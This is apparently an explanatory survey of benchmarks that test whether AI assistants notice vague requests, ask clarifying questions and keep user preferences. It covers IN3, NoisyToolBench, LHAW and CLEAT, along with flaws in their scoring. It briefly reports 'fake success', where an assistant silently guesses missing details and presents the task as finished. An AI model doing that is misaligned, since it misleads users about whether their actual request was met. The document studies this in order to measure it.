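# Benchmarks of how AI assistants recover missing details and cover user preferences in vague instructions

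## Vague requests and how a benchmark tests them

"Locate the best yoga class in my city" is an ordinary request, but an AI assistant can't carry it out properly without more information. The request doesn't name the city or specify what would make a class the best, which might be the price, the teacher, the distance from home or whether a place is free at a convenient time. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this request to introduce IN3, a benchmark of such tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems on the same work. Many benchmarks for AI agents (language models that search the web, run programs or operate software for a user) supply a complete task and test whether the agent can do it. A benchmark of vague instructions leaves out details and tests whether the assistant notices the gap, asks for or works out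 what is missing, and delivers a result that respects the user's preferences, meaning the conditions the user wants the result to meet.

An assistant that never asks for missing details can still return an answer. It can assume a city, pick the highest-rated studio and give its address and timetable. The task looks finished, but the assistant hasn't told the user that it guessed. Qian and colleagues call this "fake success", where the assistant seems to reach the goal but strays far from what the user meant.

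Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how easily missing information can go unnoticed. They ran agents on 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, first with full information and then with parts missing or blurred. When they left out the constraints, such as which data the agent must not open, agents still completed the work in 77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% with full information. But none of the runs without constraints succeeded, because every completed one broke a rule the agent had never seen. When they left out the goal instead, completion fell to 13.8%, so a user would at least have noticed that something was wrong. Because the agents had no way of knowing the missing rules, and nobody answered the questions they did ask, the zero success rate is better evidence of how much damage missing information can do unnoticed than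 of how careless the agents were.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that agents overlook missing details. It covers deep research agents, which search the web at length before answering, and sorts their responses to underspecified queries into "unaware", "assume" and "ask". "Unaware" was the most common category for every agent tested. Agents that did acknowledge the problem usually stated an assumption and carried on.

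### Underspecified, ambiguous, open-ended or mistaken

A request is vague, or underspecified, when it omits information that determines what a good result is, or states that information ambiguously. A missing detail is a piece of information that the request omits but the benchmark's makers have recorded as part of what the user wants. A clarifying question is a question the assistant asks to get a missing detail from the user.

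Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define underspecification formally in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extending an earlier benchmark called QuestBench. Let Ω be the set of all situations consistent with what the assistant knows so far, and let Y(ω) be the right answer in situation ω. The problem is underspecified if Ω contains two situations ω₁ and ω₂ with Y(ω₁) ≠ Y(ω₂). In a guessing game about animals, if the assistant knows only that the animal can swim, Ω includes both penguin and dolphin. Each useful reply to a question removes some situations, and the assistant has enough information once Y is the same in all those that remain. This condition is demanding because it assumes a single right answer, and the yoga request may have several acceptable answers even after the user has named the city and the budget.

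Whether a request is vague depends on its context as well as its wording. The definition in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) covers both the query and the available context, so the yoga request is half as vague if the assistant can see the user's address. Context can also make a seemingly complete request vague. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" seems complete until the assistant finds two people of that name in the airline's records. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 16 tasks of this kind in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. When the search result showed one record and included the second only in a count, 23 of 36 older agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it listed both records, only 6 did. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study always opened the record that had only been counted, and then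 never acted.

Ambiguity, in the narrower sense, means that the words allow several readings. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose that a question is ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. By this test, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict. "Where is the Colosseum?" also has several valid answers, but Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once, so it is not ambiguous. Open-ended questions are not ambiguous either. "How should I organize my desk?" has many good answers that do not contradict one another, and an assistant that asks for clarification has probably wasted the user's time.

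Terms vary between papers. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguity from underspecification, and use "underspecification" only for requests that nobody could fulfil without further information. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses "ambiguity" for five kinds of problem, including contradictory replies from the user. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses "underspecified" as the broad term and treats an unclear reference as one type of it. This broad sense of "underspecified" does little harm in testing assistants, because a missing city and an ambiguous "Georgia" both require finding out which place the user means.

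Researchers also disagree about which gap is harder to notice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is usually easier to notice because the competing readings are in the request, whereas nothing in the request marks a missing fact, and a model can silently fill it in. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, argue the reverse for requests to software tools, where they consider a title that fits several films subtler than a missing value. Both could be right, because tools can have required fields and ordinary questions don't. If a tool requires a city, any model that reads the tool's description can see that the city is missing, but an ambiguous name fills its field and the call goes through.

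A request can also rest on a mistake. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the user writes "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", but the folder holds one item. The request is clear and complete, but the user needs to know about the item before the folder is deleted. Questions can have the same problem. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studied about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum and found that 25% contained a false presupposition, which is a false assumption that the asker takes for granted. One person wondered why saunas do not burn people, given that water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam. The best reply corrects that assumption instead of asking a clarifying question.

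### The four parts of a benchmark

A benchmark of vague requests needs the request, a hidden record of the details the user has in mind, a way to answer the assistant's questions, and a scoring rule. Wang and colleagues' NoisyToolBench illustrates this design. One example request is to set an alarm, with no time given. Each entry stores the flawed request, the available tools, the questions the assistant should ask, their answers, and the tool calls that should follow. When the assistant asks a question, a program measures how close it is in meaning to the stored one. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the program returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns a standard refusal.

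In many other benchmarks, a *simulated user* answers the assistant's questions. This is a language model that plays the person and has the hidden details. In *MultiVerse* (2026), for example, a hidden detail might be the time of a family dinner. The benchmark has 268 hidden details across 199 tasks, and the simulated user declines to answer questions about anything else.

Two scores describe the questioning. *Recall*, or recovery, is the share of the recorded missing details that the assistant obtains. *Precision* is the share of its questions that target a recorded missing detail:

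recall = recorded details obtained / all recorded details

precision = questions that target a recorded detail / all questions asked

Suppose the record for the yoga request holds a city, a price limit and a time of day. The assistant asks for the city, the price limit, the city again, and whether the user owns a mat. Recall is 2/3. Precision is 3/4 if the repeated question earns credit, as in the formula of Huang, Zhang and colleagues, or 2/4 if it counts as waste, as it does for Wang and colleagues. Precision can be low in practice. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, agents asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

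An assistant can ask good questions and still produce a poor result, so benchmarks also score the result. *Preference coverage* is the share of the user's preferences that the assistant's summary or final result matches. If the user wants a class in a certain city, at a certain price and at a certain hour, a class that gets only the hour wrong covers two of the three preferences. A *rubric* is a list of separate pass-or-fail criteria for one task, such as "the class costs under $20" and "it starts after six". A *model judge* is a language model that grades the output. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the assistant's tool calls match the expected ones. They report that their automatic scoring, which includes this judge, was 90% accurate when compared with human assessments on 50 cases.

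Finally, the *full-information condition* supplies every detail of the same task, as in "Locate a beginners' yoga class in Leeds after six for under $20". It shows what the assistant can do when nothing is missing. Without it, a failure could mean either that the assistant asked badly or that it could not have done the task anyway. The comparison also shows how often a model succeeds without asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave a mid-sized Qwen model multiple-choice medical cases and did not let it ask questions. It picked the right option in 58% to 69% of cases with only the opening information, depending on the question set, and in 86% to 91% with the full case. If a benchmark scored only final answers, a model could therefore score fairly well without asking anything.

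### Writing vague requests and making them by removal

Benchmark designers can write vague requests from scratch. The annotators for MultiVerse wrote requests with information missing and recorded what the simulated user should know. These requests can sound like something a person would type, but the hidden record depends on what the annotators thought was missing, and two careful annotators may list different things.

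The other way is to start from a complete task and remove information. Pu and colleagues have a language model mark the pieces of a task description that could be removed. They can then delete a piece or replace it with vague words ("the file") or a generic phrase ("appropriate format"). The removed information becomes the hidden record, so there is little doubt about what was missing. The original task supplies the full-information condition and the tests for the final result. *ClarEval* (2026) does the same with programming tasks. For example, it drops the requirement that a list be in descending order, and a scripted user restores it if the assistant asks about order.

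Removing a detail can leave a complete request for a different task. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", and an assistant that carries it out has done nothing wrong. To catch such cases, Pu and colleagues ran agents on every altered task. Where all the runs ended in the same unexpected state, they used a model to judge whether the agents had correctly done a new task. They set aside 18 of 233 candidates made from 13 office tasks for this reason. Removed information can also remain outside the request, so when Huang, Li and colleagues made the variants for AM-Bench, they compared tool names, descriptions and error messages as well.

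The evidence is mixed on whether deleting a detail or making it ambiguous creates a harder test. Pu and colleagues observed that ambiguous words like "the file" often lead agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas agents have a chance to notice when a detail is missing. In AM-Bench, however, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs when the goal was missing and 25.0% when it was ambiguous. One likely reason is that AM-Bench's agents received no answers to their questions, so noticing a missing goal didn't help them, while guessing between two readings of an ambiguous goal was sometimes right.

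### What people leave out

When researchers remove details from instructions, they choose the gaps, which may not match those that people leave. Before building NoisyToolBench, Wang and colleagues examined the problems in instructions people had written. Ten volunteers each wrote one instruction for each of 100 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), on subjects from sport to finance. The researchers picked out the problematic ones from the resulting 1,000 and sorted them by hand. Of the problematic instructions, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained an error such as a mistyped password, 15.3% required something the tools could not do, and 11.3% contained a reference that could mean several things.

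The percentages in this 2024 finding are shares of the problematic requests, so they do not show that more than half of all requests lack information. The paper does not give the number of problematic requests, but the percentages would fit a total of 150 (84, 26, 23 and 17 requests) or a multiple of it. The volunteers were graduates with experience of language models, and they wrote requests on instruction for an API they had just been shown. People with a task of their own may well leave out more. The analysis does show that missing information was by far the most common fault in these volunteers' problematic requests.

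The benchmark consists of 200 clear requests that the researchers altered to contain the four faults. The models tested are now old, but the results show why questions and outcomes need separate scores. On requests with key information missing, GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52% of cases, made the right tool calls in 48% and gave the right final answer in 34%. A prompt telling it to ask when needed raised the share of expected questions to 90%, but the share of right final answers rose only to 36%. For o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the same prompt raised expected questions from 0% to 78% and right answers from 16% to 52%.

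### From forum questions to agents that act

The study of clarifying questions is older than AI agents. Rao and Daumé III (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, collected about 77,000 posts from three technical help forums on StackExchange, each with a question that a reader had asked in reply and the answer to it. They trained a model to rank possible questions by the expected value of the answer. For a post p and a question q,

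value(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a),

where the sum runs over possible answers a, P is the chance of getting that answer, and U is how useful the post becomes once the answer is added. If someone needs help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system, asking for the version scores well. Asking for the make of the wifi card scores badly, because no likely answer would help.

Rao and Daumé III also had pairs of experts choose the best of ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.15 on which question was best and 0.58 on whether a question was acceptable. A benchmark that stores one expected question and marks down the rest may therefore penalize questions that experts would accept.

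Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, took up the same problem for search engines by organising a public challenge called ClariQ, which followed the earlier datasets Qulac and MIMICS. Systems had to rate from 1 to 4 how much a request needed clarification, then choose a clarifying question. Given the request "What is Fickle Creek Farm", a system might ask whether the user wants its location, and learn that the user wants to buy its products. The organisers scored a question by how much it and its answer improved the search results. In a second stage, people talked to the leading systems and rated them for naturalness as well as relevance, because a system could otherwise reach the answer through a string of yes-or-no guesses.

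To spare the user a longer exchange, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) has systems list every plausible answer to an ambiguous question, each with a reworded question that it fits, instead of asking what the user meant. Min and colleagues examined 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and found more than half of their sample ambiguous, often in ways that only became apparent after reading Wikipedia. The first Harry Potter film, for instance, premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so a question about its release date has two plausible answers. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question.

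When a vague question asks for a date, an assistant can list every possible answer, but an agent unsure which of two reservations to cancel cannot cancel both and let the user pick. From 2024, with IN3 and NoisyToolBench, researchers moved the test to systems that carry out tasks, and *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a parallel line of agent benchmarks with simulated users that begins with τ-bench. A wrong guess does more harm when a system acts on it, but asking questions is also more disruptive. Pu and colleagues point out that in a job of dozens or hundreds of steps, each question interrupts a person who has turned to other work, delays the job until they reply, and reduces the trust that led them to delegate it.

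## The IN3 benchmark and its three scores

IN3, short for Intention-in-Interaction, introduced the yoga request. Qian and colleagues published it in 2024 with three main scores, which measure how well a model notices that a request is vague, asks about the missing details, and carries the user's answers into a final summary. They tested models from 2023, so the results are out of date, but several recent papers still use the test set. One is *CLAIM* (2026), which uses a measure of uncertainty to guide clarifying questions. A weak assistant can do well on each of the three scores, and later benchmarks have fixed some of these faults.

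### Where the tasks came from

Qian and colleagues wrote a set of seed tasks and had GPT-4 add more in rounds, showing it a sample of the existing tasks each time. They wanted everyday jobs that an agent could do with internet access, a file system, a Python notebook and a command line. They told GPT-4 to write one sentence per task, leave out most details and "keep it vague", and then filtered out near-duplicates. *CLAIM* inaccurately describes IN3 as "grounded in real-world vague user instructions". The tasks don't come from people who needed something done, and much of their vagueness comes from the instructions given to GPT-4.

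GPT-4 also drafted the annotations. It labeled each task vague or clear and listed the missing details. For each detail, it gave a level of importance, a question to ask and two or three possible answers. Human annotators then edited these drafts to fit their own views. The agent can't fully carry out the task without a level-3 detail. A level-2 detail would help the agent serve the user better but isn't necessary. A level-1 detail is so fine or so general that the task can succeed without it. For the yoga request, the city is a level-3 detail and the meaning of "best" is a level-2 detail.

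The test set has 108 tasks, of which 95 are vague and 13 are clear. The vague tasks have 350 missing details, an average of 3.68 each. The published percentages correspond to 65 details at level 3, 253 at level 2 and 32 at level 1. Another 1,261 tasks are for training.

The 95 vague tasks have only 65 level-3 details between them, so at least 30 of the tasks have no missing detail that the annotators considered essential. An assistant could do an acceptable job on those tasks without asking anything, but the benchmark would count this as misjudging a vague task. This is because the definition given to GPT-4 counts a task as vague if it lacks "some preference details that could better help the user", which is true of almost any request.

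The labels for vague and clear tasks are also inconsistent. Among the ten IN3 tasks that Qian and colleagues printed in full, "Find a list of the top-rated Anime series in 2021" is labeled clear. "Locate the nearest yoga class with the best reviews in my city" is labeled vague, and one of its missing details is what counts as the best reviews. An assistant could just as well ask whose ratings to use for the anime list. Each annotator worked on a separate share of the tasks, so the paper has no figure for how often two people would have recorded the same details.

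The annotations list what is missing and some possible answers, but not what any particular user wants. In the test, people made up their preferences as they went along. The benchmark therefore has no stored preferences to compare with finished work, which is one reason its third score is based on a summary instead.

### Three formulas and one conversation

Let T be the set of all test tasks. If the model asks a question, it counts as having judged the task vague. If it goes straight to a summary, it counts as having judged the task clear. The first score is the share of these judgements that match the annotation:

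vagueness judgement accuracy = tasks judged correctly / |T|

The other two scores use a smaller set, Tᵥ, which contains only the tasks that the model itself judged vague. For each importance level i,

missing details recover rate(i) = (1/|Tᵥ|) · Σ (level-i details the model asked about / level-i details on record)

summary intention coverage rate = (1/|Tᵥ|) · Σ (user's details in the summary / details the user gave)

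where both sums run over the tasks in Tᵥ. The recover rate gives credit for asking about a detail, whatever the user replies. The coverage rate includes anything the user mentions, even if the model didn't ask for it.

Suppose a user writes "Find me a hotel for my trip to Lisbon". The record lists one level-3 detail (the dates) and three level-2 details (the budget, the neighbourhood and whether the price should include breakfast). The assistant asks for the dates. The user says 3 to 6 May and adds that two people are travelling. The assistant then asks which neighbourhood the user prefers and whether the hotel should have a pool. The user would like to be near the river and doesn't need a pool. The assistant sums up the goal as a hotel near the river in Lisbon for two people from 3 to 6 May.

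The task is vague and the assistant asked questions, so the judgement is correct. Recovery is 1/1 at level 3, because the assistant asked for the dates, and 1/3 at level 2, because it asked about the neighbourhood but not about the budget or breakfast. The record has no level-1 details, so the formula gives 0/0 and the task has to be left out of the level-1 average. The user gave four details (the dates, the number of people, the river and the pool) and the summary contains three of them, so coverage is 75%.

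Suppose the user can't pay more than €120 a night but doesn't say so. The assistant's failure to ask about the budget lowers the level-2 recovery, but coverage stays at 75% because the user didn't state the limit. The question about the pool matches nothing in the record, and it lowers none of the three scores. If the assistant had asked nothing, its judgement would be wrong, but the other two averages would exclude the conversation.

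### Eight users and four models

Qian and colleagues also built a model to do well on the benchmark. They had two copies of GPT-4 hold conversations about the training tasks, one playing the user and the other the assistant. The assistant copy was given the recorded missing details. It asked one question at a time, suggested possible answers, and finished with a summary of the goal. The user copy either gave curt replies or enthusiastically added extra information. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on these conversations to produce Mistral-Interact, which they designed to question the user and then pass a clear request to an agent.

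The researchers recruited eight people of undergraduate level, who divided the 108 test tasks among themselves. Each person imagined needing the task done and answered the model's questions freely. The participants also counted the model's questions, the details they gave and the details that reached the summary. GPT-4 matched the questions to the recorded missing details. The researchers checked about 5% each of the participants' counts and GPT-4's matches, and all passed. A check of that size can rule out frequent errors, but it could miss occasional ones.

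| | Mistral-Interact | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness judgement accuracy | 85.19% | 82.41% | 79.63% | 49.07% |
| Recover rate, level 3 | 72.28% | 75.22% | 60.98% | 68.42% |
| Recover rate, level 2 | 67.08% | 63.14% | 38.76% | 56.94% |
| Recover rate, level 1 | 27.94% | 37.50% | 28.92% | 23.08% |
| Summary intention coverage | 96.37% | 100.00% | 61.87% | 91.43% |
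| Details asked about per task | 4.52 | 4.78 | 5.80 | 3.91 |
| Rounds of conversation per task | 4.15 | 2.69 | 3.02 | 1.62 |

Mistral-Interact did well for a seven-billion-parameter model in 2024. It had the best judgement accuracy and recovered the most level-2 details, while GPT-4 led on the other measures of recovery and on coverage. Mistral-Interact's questions were also easier to answer. It asked about 1.26 details per round, compared with more than two for the other models, and suggested answers for 84% of the details it asked about, compared with 40% to 48% for the others.

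Mistral-Interact had an advantage over the other three models, though, because it had learned from more than a thousand annotated tasks what kind of detail IN3's annotators tend to record. GPT-4 had a different advantage, because the annotators worked from its drafts. Before the main test, Qian and colleagues ran a trial on the ten printed tasks and found that GPT-4's judgements were closest to the annotators', which they took as a reason to let GPT-4 play the user in the training conversations. But the judgements were close partly because the annotators had been editing GPT-4's suggestions.

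In the published version of the paper, Qian and colleagues attribute the similarity between GPT-4 and Mistral-Interact to the training conversations, which GPT-4 wrote. They suggest that the smaller model recovers fewer level-3 details because it has less world knowledge. The two models' judgement accuracy differs by only three tasks (92 correct against 89), which is too small a difference to rank them.

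### A program that always asks

A program that replied to every request with a question would be more accurate than all four models at judging whether a task is vague. It would be right about the 95 vague tasks and wrong about the 13 clear ones, for an accuracy of 95/108, or 87.96%.

Only 12% of the tasks in the main test were clear, so the score mostly measures how willing a model is to ask. In the ten-task trial, four tasks were clear. LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, judged six of the ten correctly, as would a program that always asks, and Mistral-7B judged eight correctly. In the main test, LLaMA-2 reached 80% and Mistral-7B dropped to 49%. Ten tasks are too few to prove much, but this reversal is what one would expect if LLaMA-2 asked almost regardless of the request. Qian and colleagues noted in the trial that LLaMA-2 could not recognise goals that were already clear.

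Separate scores for vague and clear tasks would solve the problem. The published totals are not enough to calculate these for the original four models, since Mistral-Interact's 92 correct judgements could cover all 13 clear tasks or none of them.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to ask when a question is likely to improve the outcome. In October 2026 they reported a judgement accuracy of 83.95% on IN3. They used the official test split, and the figures fit its 108 tasks. They ran the evaluation three times, which makes 324 judgements, and 272/324 is 83.95%. Most of the other accuracies in their main comparison are also multiples of 1/324. CLEAT's accuracy is therefore lower than Mistral-Interact's 85.19% on the same tasks, and four percentage points lower than that of a program that always asks.

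*CLEAT* also reports that the agent asked on 85.6% of the vague tasks, or 244 of 285 over three runs. The remaining 28 correct judgements must have come from the 39 clear tasks, which is about 72%. That figure is rough, because it rests on 13 different tasks. The program that always asks is right on all of the vague tasks and none of the clear ones. If vague and clear tasks had equal weight, the agent would score about 79% and the program 50%. Yet the agent, which can tell the two kinds of task apart, has a lower overall accuracy than the program, which doesn't try to.

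The same problem affects comparisons between older and newer models. Without further training, Qwen3-4B scored 65.74% on IN3 and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 70.06%. LLaMA-2, a much older model, scored 79.63%, more likely because it asked questions more readily than because it understood the requests better.

A model can also respond well to a vague task without asking a question. One request in *CLEAT* is for a Python script that reads a data file and calculates the average, without specifying which column. The untrained model wrote a script that always used the first column. In a sampled run, the trained model wrote one that lets the user name the column. This handles the missing detail, but under IN3's rule the model has misjudged the task because it didn't ask.

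### Tasks that drop out of the recover rate

The recover rate is an average over the tasks that the model judged vague, so a vague task on which the model asks nothing doesn't lower it. Mistral-7B benefited most from this. It judged 53 tasks correctly, so it can have asked questions on at most 53 of the 95 vague tasks. Suppose that the skipped tasks count as zero and that they contain as many level-3 details as the others. Its level-3 recovery would then be at most

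68.42% × 53/95 = 38.2%

If it also judged all 13 clear tasks correctly, it asked on only 40 vague tasks and the figure drops to 28.8%.

The same calculation gives 47% to 55% for LLaMA-2 and 60% to 70% for both GPT-4 and Mistral-Interact. In the published table, Mistral-7B scores 68% at level 3 and LLaMA-2 scores 61%, but Mistral-7B falls well behind when the skipped tasks are included. The calculation can't show whether GPT-4 keeps its small lead over Mistral-Interact. It also assumes that level-3 details are evenly spread, which is a strong assumption because a model may be more likely to ask when something essential is missing. If Mistral-7B skipped mainly the tasks that had no level-3 detail, its true figure would be higher than 38%.

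*CLEAT* corrects this fault by averaging over every task that the annotators marked as vague, whether or not the agent asked questions. It also combines the three levels into one score that gives more weight to important details. On this score, CLEAT recovered 67.58% of the missing details, compared with 54.26% for the same model without training. These figures aren't comparable with Mistral-Interact's 72.28%, which covers only level-3 details and leaves out tasks where the agent asked nothing. CLEAT also used a different source for the user's replies, another Qwen model that both played the user and graded the conversations.

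The second weakness of the recover rate is that it doesn't penalize useless questions. LLaMA-2 asked about more details per task than any other model and recovered the smallest share at levels 3 and 2, but the table doesn't show how many of its questions were irrelevant. Qian and colleagues did count this in the ten-task trial. Only 7 of LLaMA-2's 23 questions matched a recorded detail (30%), compared with 7 of Mistral-7B's 8 (88%) and 16 of GPT-4's 24 (67%). They did not include this measure of question precision in the main test.

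*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone for a particular user, addresses both weaknesses. A model judge splits the agent's messages into separate requests for information and matches each one against a list of requirements that the agent can only learn by asking. The benchmark then computes recall and precision from counts pooled over all tasks, crediting each requirement only once.

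If the agent asks nothing on a task, that task's requirements still count toward the total, so recall falls. Asking about an irrelevant detail or asking about the same thing twice lowers precision. With pooling, a task with six missing requirements counts six times as much as a task with one, whereas IN3 gives every task in its average the same weight.

The results of *iPrefBench* also cast doubt on IN3's emphasis on how a model asks questions. Qian and colleagues reported six scores besides the three main ones, including three about the answers that the model suggests to the user. In iPrefBench, all the agents phrased their questions almost perfectly once they had decided to ask. Their main failure was that they often didn't recognise the need to ask. Suggested answers still mattered in some cases. For example, agents sometimes asked which colour the user wanted without listing the in-stock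 colours shown on the screen, so the user had to look them up.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns part of IN3's data into a training environment called IntentionGym, with 40 tasks for testing and a different score. A simulated user answers the assistant's questions, and the assistant earns credit for each missing detail it uncovers. Important details earn more credit, and asking about several details in one question brings a penalty. The score is the sum of these credits and can exceed 1. GPT-4o scored 1.90, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.59 and GPT-4o-mini 0.25.

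None of those numbers is a recover rate, and they depend on the set-up. Without further training, Qwen3-4B scored 1.74 in *UserRL*, where GPT-4o played the user in the evaluation, and the equivalent of 1.86 in *CLEAT*, where a Qwen model played the user. This 0.12 difference is about half of the 0.24 that CLEAT's training added in the same environment, so readers comparing papers could easily mistake a change of set-up for an improvement.

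### Summaries that leave out nothing

The coverage rate is the percentage of the user's own statements that the assistant retains, so an assistant that asks little has little to remember. An assistant that asks one question and repeats the answer scores 100%. Mistral-7B averaged only 1.62 rounds of conversation per task and still reached 91.43%, while LLaMA-2 asked about far more and scored 61.87%. Part of that gap could come from LLaMA-2 having more answers to keep track of, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4 asked about nearly five details per task and left out nothing.

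The score also doesn't penalize additions to the summary. Qian and colleagues intended it to reflect summaries "without repetitions or omissions", but the formula counts only omissions. In the ten-task trial, they listed assumed or hallucinated details among the faults they found in the models' summaries. If the assistant in the Lisbon conversation had included all four of the user's details and added a four-star rating the user hadn't requested, its coverage would still have been 100%.

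A more serious limitation is that a complete summary can describe something impossible. To show how well Mistral-Interact handles unexpected information, Qian and colleagues print a conversation about a homemade pizza recipe. The user wants the pizza to be gluten-free and chooses a Margherita, then asks for wholewheat flour and mentions disliking tomatoes. Mistral-Interact's summary lists all four preferences, so its coverage is 100%. But wholewheat flour contains gluten, and a Margherita normally has tomato sauce. A good assistant would have pointed out these conflicts before finishing. The coverage rate doesn't reflect them because it only compares the summary with what the user said.

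### Ten tasks carried out

In a small test of what happens after the summary, Qian and colleagues gave ten vague tasks from the test set to XAgent, an agent system that ran on GPT-4. XAgent divides a task into subtasks, sets milestones for each, and uses tools such as web search and a Python notebook to reach them. It received each task twice, first in its original vague form and then as the summary Mistral-Interact had written after talking to a user. That user then marked which subtasks and milestones were unnecessary and which were too general.

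The share of unnecessary subtasks fell from 22.22% with the vague tasks to 1.85% with the summaries, which is consistent with one subtask out of 54. Unnecessary milestones fell from 21.48% to 7.81%, and the share of subtasks that were too general fell from 22.22% to zero. The agent also made slightly fewer tool calls per subtask, 4.79 instead of 5.22.

One of the ten requests was for a study plan for law school exams in two months. Given only this request, XAgent planned to gather material on every relevant law subject and assess the reliability of each source. In the conversation, the user said they were struggling with criminal law, expected essay questions, preferred to study alone and had five hours a day. XAgent's new plan focused on criminal law essays.

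The comparison is fair evidence that an agent plans better when it knows what the user wants, but weak evidence about Mistral-Interact. The users marked both plans against the detailed goal, which the agent had not seen when making the first plan. For example, a plan that covers all law subjects is a sensible response to a request that doesn't name one, but it counts as too general once the user has mentioned criminal law. Any assistant that got the same details would presumably have produced a similar improvement, and the researchers didn't run the test with another model asking the questions. They also chose only tasks that Mistral-Interact had correctly judged vague, so the test leaves out the cases where the model failed to ask.

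The users judged the plans, not the finished work, so no score measures whether the study plan was any good or whether the Python scripts ran. In one of the ten summaries, the task is to write a script that converts MP3 files to WAV "while prioritizing smaller file sizes", although WAV files are usually much larger than the MP3s they come from. XAgent could have planned this task without any unnecessary subtasks and still have disappointed the user.

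Later benchmarks have fixed this fault by grading the end result. *InteractComp* (2025) criticises IN3 for focusing on general conversation and lacking search tasks with checkable answers. It gives search agents ambiguous questions whose one- or two-word answers they can find only after getting more details from the user. Unlike IN3, it also tests agents with all the details supplied. In that condition, the best model answered 71.50% of the questions correctly, so it failed on more than a quarter of them for reasons other than a missing detail. Another environment in *UserRL*, built on a travel benchmark called UserBench, scores the options that the assistant finally recommends.

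Requiring a short answer makes grading simple, but it also restricts the benchmark to requests that have one. Most of IN3's tasks have no single short answer. Even when the user has explained everything, a study plan or a script can be written in many acceptable ways, so a program can't check it against one or two words.

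## Which missing details matter

IN3's importance levels are the annotators' opinions. Qian and colleagues did not test them by removing details one at a time to see whether the agent's work got worse. For a yoga class, the annotators are surely right that the city matters more than the meaning of "best", but other cases are harder to judge by reading. The name of an output file looks trivial, but another program may depend on it. The agent may also be able to find a missing input file by listing the folder, even though the omission looks serious.

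Researchers have tried three ways of measuring how important a missing detail is. Pu and colleagues remove a detail and check whether agents fail. *From Questions to Decisions* uses optimization software to compute whether a detail changes the best plan. *CLEAT* compares an agent's performance when it asks about a detail with its performance when it carries on as usual. These methods can give the same detail very different ratings.

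### From an opinion to a trial

LHAW, the procedure that Pu and colleagues use to make vague tasks out of complete ones, also begins with an opinion. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reads the complete task and marks short pieces of information whose loss it expects to matter. It classes each piece as part of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context, and gives it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value. *Guessability* is how easily the agent could recover the right value alone. Together they give

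priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Suppose the task is to calculate a payroll from an attendance file and save it under a given name. Using the wrong output name would make the task fail, and the agent can't find the right one in the folder, so the name has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Using the wrong attendance file would also make the task fail, but the agent could find the right one there, so the file has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A cosmetic detail with a criticality of 0 has a priority of 0, however hard it is to guess.

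The model then rewrites the request with one or two of the pieces missing, and an agent attempts each variant three times. Every run ends in a *terminal state*, the list of checkpoints it passed and failed. If no run succeeds, the variant is *outcome-critical*. If at least one succeeds but the runs end in different states, it is *divergent*. If all the runs succeed and end in the same state, it is *benign*. A variant is a *new task* if every run fails in the same state and a model judge finds that the agent correctly completed the shortened request.

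Of the 233 office variants made by deletion, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The researchers had told the model to mark only details whose removal would be critical, so its selections were a fair guide but often wrong. When the researchers replaced the details with vague words instead of deleting them, outcome-critical variants rose to 173 and benign ones fell to 5.

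The released benchmark has 285 variants from three existing benchmarks: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues chose roughly this mix. For MCP-Atlas, they sampled 100 of the 666 variants they made to get 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign ones. An agent's average score therefore depends partly on how many hard variants they kept.

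The table gives the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved in at least one of three runs. In the "can ask" columns, a simulated user answered questions about the removed pieces.

| Model | Full information | One piece removed | One removed, can ask | Two pieces removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
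| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

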